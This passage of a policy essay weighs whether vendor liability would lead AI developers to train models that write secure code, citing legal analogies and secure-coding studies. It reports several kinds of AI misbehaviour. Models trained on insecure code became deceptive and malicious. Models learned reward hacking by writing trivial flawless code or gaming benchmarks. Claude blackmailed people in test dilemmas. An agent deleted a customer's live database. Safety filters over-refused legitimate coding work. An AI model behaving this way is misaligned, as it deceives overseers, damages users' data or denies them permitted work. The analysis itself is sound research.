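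Liability had also made new planes scarce and expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to that increase. Pilots kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes instead, and those crashed more often. A recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s surely hurt sales too, so liability may not explain the whole fall.

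Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the 1994 law even though it took away their members' right to sue. Cessna, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, started again soon afterward.

### Medical implants

In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from DuPont. Many broke apart in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont generally won in court, but its defense cost tens of millions of dollars. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants or restricted their sales.

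*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical technology before and after this surge in lawsuits. Implant patenting fell substantially relative to the rest. The suppliers' patenting on polymers (the family of materials that includes Teflon) didn't change significantly.

So the threat of liability hurt companies that made implants much more than the suppliers that patients were suing. This makes sense for DuPont, because implants were such a tiny part of its business that it could give up those customers with little loss, while an implant company without a supplier had nothing to sell.

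Patents don't show whether patients were better or worse off, though, and some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous. News about failed implants could also have discouraged inventors, even if every supplier had stayed.

Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most lawsuits if the materials meet the agreed specifications. Model developers might ask for something similar, since they also sell a general-purpose ingredient to companies whose products they don't control. But they have a weaker case than DuPont, which couldn't have fixed a bad jaw implant by changing its Teflon, because they can train a model to write code with fewer flaws.

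### Bans on shared passwords

Governments can also require a secure default without changing who pays victims. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. The attackers used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Owners often didn't notice, so neither they nor the manufacturers had much reason to care, and the attacked websites bore the cost.

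Since January 2020, California has required any connected device with a preset password to have a unique one or make the owner choose a new login before using it. Victims can't sue under the law, which only government lawyers can enforce. Britain banned shared and easily guessed default passwords in April 2024, and a regulator there can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

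No study seems to have measured whether either ban reduced attacks, and a good one would be hard to do. Old devices stay online for years. A manufacturer that changes its passwords for California will often sell the same device everywhere, which leaves no clean comparison group. Attackers can also stop guessing passwords and exploit other flaws.

But these bans have one big advantage over liability. Anyone can check compliance by buying two devices and comparing their passwords, and nobody has to prove what caused a particular attack or what the victim lost. A rule that new AI-built apps must start out private would be just as easy to check, but a requirement that they be secure, like the broader duty in Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, is much harder.

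### Laws that only require disclosure

Before states began to require breach notices, a company could lose its customers' data and tell nobody. Victims of identity theft bore much of the cost and often couldn't tell where the thief got their details. California's notification law took effect in 2003, and every other state eventually followed. The notices can damage a company's reputation and give people a chance to protect themselves, but these laws don't make the company repay victims.

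States passed data breach disclosure laws on different dates, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare identity theft reports to the FTC across states and years. Their paper, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

That is a small effect, and the data have problems. Many victims never report identity theft to the FTC, and a notice may prompt some to report it, which would hide part of the benefit. A company that has to notify Californians may also notify everyone else, so states without a law could have benefited too.

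Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, later tested the laws with more years of data. For each state that passed a law, the study built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states. The details of the laws turned out to matter a lot:

- Laws that required notice to a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%.
- Basic notice to consumers had only a small effect, as did a right for victims to sue.
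- Laws that required notice even for low-risk breaches *increased* reports by about 4%.

The weak effect of a right to sue suggests that private lawsuits do little to discipline careless companies, which fits the difficulties that data breach victims have in US courts. But this finding concerns suits over breach notices, and a right to sue for the full loss might have more effect. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the question of whether disclosure laws work as "far from settled".

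Disclosure also helps more with some kinds of data than others. Patients who learn that their Social Security numbers leaked can freeze their credit, but they can do little about leaked psychiatric records.

### How does AI-written code compare?

The cases differ in whether the responsible party could fix the problem, whether others could verify the fix, whether harm could move elsewhere and whether suppliers could leave. The table gives rough judgments on each.

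| Case | Could the responsible party fix it? | Was the fix easy to verify? | Could harm move elsewhere? | Could suppliers leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | Yes, shops could buy terminals | Yes | Yes, to stripes, stolen cards and perhaps online | Hardly, since most shops need cards |
| Bank transfer scams | Partly, since many start on other platforms | Partly | Yes, to payments abroad | Yes, but no clear sign that they did |
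| Health-data suppliers | Largely | Only by an investigation | Unknown | Yes, by avoiding health customers |
| Old aircraft | Pilots could take more care | Partly, from inspections and flight plans | Earlier, to old and homebuilt planes | Yes, and some had before the law |
| Medical implants | Mostly no | No | Not studied | Yes, and they did |
| Shared passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes, to other flaws | Unlikely |
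| Breach notices | Partly | The notice, yes, but not the security | Yes, to data from other sources | Unlikely |

**Could the vendor fix it?** A vendor is fairly well placed to fix flaws in AI-written code. It has much more control over its assistant's code than DuPont had over jaw implants, and an improvement reaches every customer who uses the new version. It is less able to fix flaws that depend on what each app is for, or flaws in apps that already exist. A bank can watch old accounts with new software, but a vendor that doesn't host its customers' apps may have no access to them.

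The case for moving liability for AI-generated software is probably weakest on whether the fix would be easy to verify. A card network could tell from a single payment whether the shop had used a chip terminal, but a single app can't show whether an assistant is safe, because the same request can produce a safe rule one day and an unsafe one the next. Narrow precautions are much easier to verify. An outsider can check whether new apps start out private, and a saved log can show whether the vendor tested one patient's account against another's. But a narrow precaution can meet the standard and still leave a weakness, as American chip cards did by keeping the magnetic stripe.

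**Harm could move elsewhere in two ways.** If assistants stopped writing bad access rules, thieves would look for other flaws, though that might take them more time. And if liability made the safest assistants expensive, some people would use a free model on their own computer, with no security scan and, as with a homebuilt plane, no vendor to sue. A study that counted only breaches at liable vendors would miss breaches in the software these people made, just as Britain's 21% fall leaves out scams that sent money abroad.

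**Could suppliers leave?** The largest vendors almost certainly wouldn't stop selling coding assistants, because writing code is a big part of their business. But they could easily leave the riskiest parts of the market, as DuPont did. With more liability, vendors whose terms already bar health records might start enforcing those bans by refusing to build anything that looks like a clinic app. Patients would be safer if clinics then bought a well-tested product, but not if the firm building the app got around the ban by telling the assistant it was a booking system for a hair salon.

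## Would liability lead vendors to train models that write secure code by default?

If claims against vendors began to succeed, most vendors would probably start with changes that are cheaper than retraining a model, such as built-in instructions, automatic scans and safer settings. Many vendors rent their model and couldn't retrain it. The companies that do train models could probably reduce some common flaws at little cost, but there is much weaker evidence that training would reduce flaws like the clinic's, where the right code depends on who should see what.

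### Telling a model to write secure code

The simplest change is to add a sentence about security to each request. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent writes a function, a file or a large part of a program from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests check that the code works and then attack it. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code in 25.1% of tasks.

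The team then reran four of the models with one extra sentence in the prompt, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
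| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

Adding the reminder takes almost no effort and greatly improved three of the four models, but even the best model still failed more than half the tasks. Those three models reached about 50% on memory errors and unsafe file paths, but stayed near the bottom on code that reveals information it should withhold. That makes sense, because a model can check an input's length without knowing anything about the users, but to decide which records to hide, it has to work out who will be asking for them.

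Other experiments showed a larger drop in working code. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) report in *SecPI* that security instructions lowered the scores of two OpenAI models on ordinary coding problems, by 6.2% for o3 and 4.1% for o4-mini.

A rise in the share of apps that are secure can also overstate the improvement if fewer apps work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested whether giving a model written security requirements helps when it builds the server side of a web app. Across three small sets of runs, the share of working apps that resisted every attack rose from 70% to 84%. But the number of working apps fell from 73 to 58, so the number that both worked and were secure fell slightly, from 51 to 49. Instructions written to match the attacks did better, with 58 secure apps out of 67 working ones, but a vendor doesn't know in advance which attacks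 its customers will face.

### What else a vendor can change

A company that trains models can change the examples they learn from. Wang and colleagues used a model to search a public collection of coding problems and pick out 1,327 whose solutions might contain a vulnerability. A stronger model solved each problem after being told to list and address the possible weaknesses. The team then removed the security instructions and trained smaller models on the solutions, so that these models would learn to consider possible weaknesses without being asked.

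Training one model, QwQ 32B, this way cost under $100. The share of its code that was both working and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on short tasks, but only from about 18% to 22% on whole web back ends. On ordinary coding problems, the effect on the four models ranged from a 6.8% loss to a 2% gain. All four are much smaller than the models that leading vendors sell, so the cost and the gain could be quite different for those.

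Developers can also change what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, and training makes it more likely to write programs like the ones that scored well. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a simple score:

score = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × security rating

A program that passes every test but gets the worst security rating scores 0.6, while one that does nothing, and so contains no flaws, scores 0.4. In the paper's pilot, the scanner found no flaws in any program, so the model couldn't have learned anything from the security rating.

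Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a second model to spot security flaws and rewarded the coding model for avoiding them. Because "empty code would always be 'safe'", they penalized programs whose length differed greatly from the original model's answer. On three small models, a combined score for security and working code rose by 2 to 3.5 points (the paper's figure of about 10% is relative to the starting score). The score for working code alone changed by −1.4 to +2.4 points. Two older training methods lowered the combined score, and one of them cut one model's working-code score from 52% to 24%.

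Vendors that can't retrain a model can still change its built-in instructions. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for harmless requests that led models to write insecure Python, then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions using a scanner's warnings as feedback. The resulting instructions cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48% and left test results essentially unchanged, at an average one-time cost of $150. They also helped on 203 tasks adapted from real coding sessions. But the study used the same scanner to guide the revisions and measure the results, so some of the improvement may only reflect code that avoids triggering the scanner's rules. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) had a model identify each task's likely risks first. This improved security on whole back ends, but slightly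 less of the code worked.

Vendors could also scan and repair code before the customer sees it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this with four Claude models on 26 Python requests. Two scanners and a reviewing model reported problems, and the model that wrote the code tried to fix them. The scanners' findings fell by 29% for the model with the cleanest first drafts and by 69% for the one with the worst. However, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding, and none of the paper's four measures shows whether the repaired code still worked.

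A different model might review code better than the model that wrote it. For 44% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six models solved the task securely, while the best single model did so for 25%.

A platform that hosts apps can also make apps private or keep new database tables closed by default. There seems to be no published experiment on how many breaches this prevents or how many apps it breaks. The advantage of these defaults is that they don't depend on how well the model codes, though the assistant could undo them.

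All these results deserve some skepticism. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more secure, faster or easier to maintain, and reran 66 of the techniques on one model. It compared them with a simple method, which was to generate several versions and keep the one an automatic ranker scored highest. Given the same number of model calls, only one technique clearly beat this method at the technique's main goal, and one in 66 could easily be chance. The security techniques reduced scanner findings much more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

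A vendor may therefore improve security as much by generating extra drafts as by using a clever technique. But it has to pay for the drafts on every request, whereas it pays for training once per model.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

Within coding, security training seems to carry over fairly well to new types of flaw and new languages. When Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B only on injection flaws, the share of its code that was both working and secure rose by about 9 points on memory flaws. Training on memory flaws raised the share on injection flaws by about 25 points. Models trained only on Python also improved in other languages, by 4.5 to 14 points. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains on types of flaw left out of training.

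A model that avoids a flaw in one setting may not avoid it in another. Wu and colleagues tested each vulnerability in tasks of three sizes, and the best model avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes only 12% of the time.

Training a model to write insecure code can also change its behavior outside coding. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in ordinary conversations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this didn't happen when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

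Later studies mostly confirm the effect, though not for every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found worse behavior after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured a 23-point rise in deception in one model, but cites work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further training on good behavior made the problem almost disappear in standard tests, but some of it came back when the instructions resembled the original coding data.

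So developers have a reason to keep insecure code out of training data even if nobody can sue them. But this research used training sets full of bad answers, which is far from normal training. It also doesn't show that training on secure code makes models more careful in general, only that the models trained on it didn't turn malicious.

Anthropic's work on ethical behavior is a looser comparison. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to train Claude not to do things like blackmail people in fictional dilemmas. Training on examples of Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons reduced it to about 3%. But training on dilemmas so close to the test didn't reduce bad behavior in separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their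 own dilemmas, did as well on the test and better in the audits.

If secure coding works the same way, a developer should teach a model to reason about who might attack an app, not just show it thousands of corrected programs. Wang and colleagues' method is a step in that direction. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended values changes what it learns from later examples. Documents about software security might also help, but nobody seems to have tried this.

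Anthropic's researchers disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about how well training can correct a model's bad behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten measurable problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Insecure code is easier to measure than most bad behavior, which is a reason to be more optimistic about training models to avoid common flaws.

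### What vendors have done without liability

Vendors have already made some improvements, usually after something embarrassing or visible.

- GitHub added a filter to Copilot in February 2023 that blocks some insecure patterns, including SQL injection and passwords written into the code. Researchers had been publishing Copilot's flaws since 2021.
- Lovable introduced its security scan in April 2025, a month after an employee of its competitor Replit reported that Lovable apps were leaking data.
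- Replit began to separate test databases from live ones in July 2025, after its agent deleted a customer's live database.
- Anthropic added a security review command to Claude Code in August 2025, citing the growing amount of code that AI writes.
- Supabase closed new tables by default in 2026 because AI tools were creating them with no human checking.

None of these changes followed a court ruling against a vendor. Bad publicity, competition and customer complaints evidently have some effect, so supporters of liability have to show that it would add to that effect.

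But nearly all of these measures add a check or change a setting around the model, and several responded to a failure that outsiders had already found. Vendors face no such pressure over a flaw that nobody has reported. Wu and colleagues suggest that models write secure code mostly as a side effect of writing good code, possibly because developers train them to pass tests of whether the code works, which is also what customers notice.

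### From a lawsuit to a training run

The argument for liability is that a successful claim makes the vendor expect more claims, until preventing flaws costs less than paying the claims. Schneier makes this argument about Google's AI search summaries, and thinks users would benefit if liability forced Google to invest enough to make harmful errors extremely rare.

In the United States, liability caps and the economic loss rule block most claims, which weakens the argument that liability would lead vendors to train models to write secure code. If the law changed and some claims succeeded, a vendor's decision to retrain its model would depend on how much of the harm it expected to pay for.

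Take an invented vendor that trains its own model and has 100,000 customers who each pay $2,400 a year. Flaws in the code cause $50 million of harm a year, and better training would halve that. The training itself costs little, but the more cautious model sometimes writes code that doesn't work, and 2% of customers leave:

2% × 100,000 × $2,400 = $4.8 million a year

$4.8 million ÷ $25 million of harm prevented = 19%

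The vendor gains from the training only if it expects to pay more than 19 cents of every dollar of harm. If 30% of the harm led to lawsuits, 40% of those succeeded and the winners recovered half of their losses, it would pay:

30% × 40% × 50% = 6%

The training would then save the vendor $1.5 million in damages but cost it $4.8 million in sales, so the vendor wouldn't do it, even though the public would be $25 million better off. If only 0.5% of customers left, the lost sales would be $1.2 million, and the same weak liability would be enough to make the training worthwhile. How much the training reduces the model's ability to write working code therefore matters about as much as the law does. The better recent experiments found a reduction close to zero, which is probably the best reason to think that even modest liability could work.

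Another problem is that the vendor that pays damages may not have trained the model. A vendor that rents its model could demand compensation from the model developer, but a small app builder has little bargaining power against a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. It could more realistically switch to a safer model, if someone published reliable flaw rates. Vendor liability would therefore put direct pressure on training only at vendors that train their own models, unless the law also held model developers liable.

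Timing also weakens the incentive. An attacker may exploit a flaw years after the assistant wrote it, and the lawsuit takes years more. By then the vendor has replaced the model several times, so it would have to act on a forecast of future claims. A large company can do that, but a startup that may not exist in three years has little reason to. Insurance could bring the cost forward, but only if the premium depended on how often the assistant writes flawed code.

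### Cheaper ways to respond

A vendor that faces more liability can respond by adding warnings, which costs almost nothing. If courts accept a warning as a defense, vendors will have less reason to do anything harder, such as training models to write secure code by default.

A vendor can also refuse risky work. In Wu and colleagues' tests, some of Claude Fable 5's attempts failed because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them, so refusals already leave some customers without working code. Broader refusals, such as turning down anything that involves medical records, would also block careful programmers.

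Higher prices would fall hardest on small customers. If an average app causes $500 of expected harm a year, as in the earlier two-flaw example, a hobbyist who pays $20 a month brings in $240. A vendor that had to pay for all the harm would lose money on that customer unless it raised the price or dropped the cheap plan. Liability is partly supposed to have this effect, although the vendor may drop safe apps along with risky ones. Schneier accepts that liability could leave many current uses of AI agents without a business case.

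Lawmakers should worry most about vendors training models to pass the test a court uses. Kadam's review found that training against a single automatic measure encourages cheating, including models that learn to write trivial code because it has no flaws to find. In a subtler case, Kutasov and colleagues found that their first approach did fix the behavior on the test, which made the remaining problems harder to detect. If courts relied on a public benchmark, vendors could get excellent scores while their customers' apps stayed almost as insecure as before.

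### Models whose makers are out of reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a contract, a subscription or a vendor. The model's maker may be in a country where a US judgment is hard to enforce, and may earn nothing from the copy that wrote the flawed code.

For now, people who switch to an open-weight model don't give up much security. Kimi-K3 wrote code that both worked and was secure in 16.4% of Wu and colleagues' tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best model. If liability made commercial assistants much safer but also more expensive, the gap would grow, and the people most likely to switch would be those least able to pay for a breach.

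However, most people who can't program don't run a model themselves. They use a website that runs it for them, and patients could sue the company behind that website as a vendor, whatever model it uses. A company that uses an open-weight model is also in a better position than one that rents a closed model, because it can retrain the model. Wang and colleagues tested their $100 method entirely on open-weight models that other companies had made. So open-weight models are a gap in any liability scheme, but mainly for users with some technical skill.

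### Which kind of liability would work best?

| Design | What it rewards | The easiest way around it | Would the clinic's patients collect from the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Any fix that costs less than the harm, including training | Leave risky markets | Yes, if it can pay |
| Negligence | Checks that a court can see | Run the checks and neglect training | Only if it skipped a reasonable check |
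| Safe harbor tied to flaw rates | A lower measured flaw rate | Train for the test | Not if it qualified |
| Liability for listed flaws | Removing those flaws | Ignore all other flaws | Only if their flaw is on the list |
| Required insurance | Whatever lowers the premium | Find an undemanding insurer | Only if it is liable, up to the policy limit |

In theory, strict liability is the rule most likely to improve training, because the vendor pays for flaws even if no court could tell whether it trained the model well enough. Senators Durbin and Hawley included a form of it in the AI LEAD Act, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for applying it to dangerous AI systems more generally. Polinsky and Shavell would object to its legal costs. It would also make vendors pay for flaws that only the customer could have prevented, and they might respond by refusing customers, as DuPont did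 with implant makers.

A negligence standard avoids some of that, and the Biden administration's 2023 strategy favored something like it. But courts can judge a missing scan more easily than a training decision, so a negligence standard would mostly lead vendors to add scans. That isn't a bad result if the scans work. The AI LEAD Act's negligence claim covers training, so it would give lawyers a reason to ask for a developer's internal flaw rates.

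A safe harbor tied to measured flaw rates would most directly reward vendors for training models to write secure code, because protection would depend on the code the models write. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed exactly this. The 2023 strategy and Jim Dempsey of Stanford would base protection on a company's development practices, while the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed protecting AI developers certified by a private standards body.

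The measurement would have to be much better than today's. On an 80-task test like Veracode's, a model with a true pass rate of 70% could score anywhere from about 60% to 80% by chance. Narrowing that range to two points either way would take about 2,000 tasks. The tasks would have to be secret and change often, and code that doesn't work would have to count as a failure, or a vendor could pass by refusing everything. Each type of flaw would also need its own threshold, because an average would let a vendor make up for poor results on one type with good results on another. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the six models together solved 34% of the memory-safety tasks securely but under 1% of those on information exposure.

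Requiring insurance, which LawAI favors for certain uses of AI, would ensure that a small app builder can pay damages. But insurance doesn't create liability, so it has to accompany one of the other designs. Cyber insurers' mixed record is also a reason to doubt that it would improve security much.

Liability for a list of well-known flaws fits the technical evidence best. Dempsey's proposal for a minimum standard works roughly this way, and the law professors Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky have proposed automatic liability for the worst practices and a safe harbor for good ones. The list could include login pages that never check the password, secret keys in code sent to the browser, and tables of personal data with no access rules. These are mistakes in nearly every app, and vendors can test for them. Critics usually object that companies will do only what the list requires and that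 the list will go out of date. A regulator could reduce the second problem by updating the list every year based on reported breaches.

The clinic's flaw shows how hard the list would be to write. An entry for "broken access control" would make the vendor responsible for every misjudgment about who may see what, while an entry for "a table of personal data with no access rules" would miss the clinic's flaw, because the clinic's table had a rule. The list would need something like "an app that holds health records and lets one patient open another's file", which a vendor could test for with two accounts before publishing the app.
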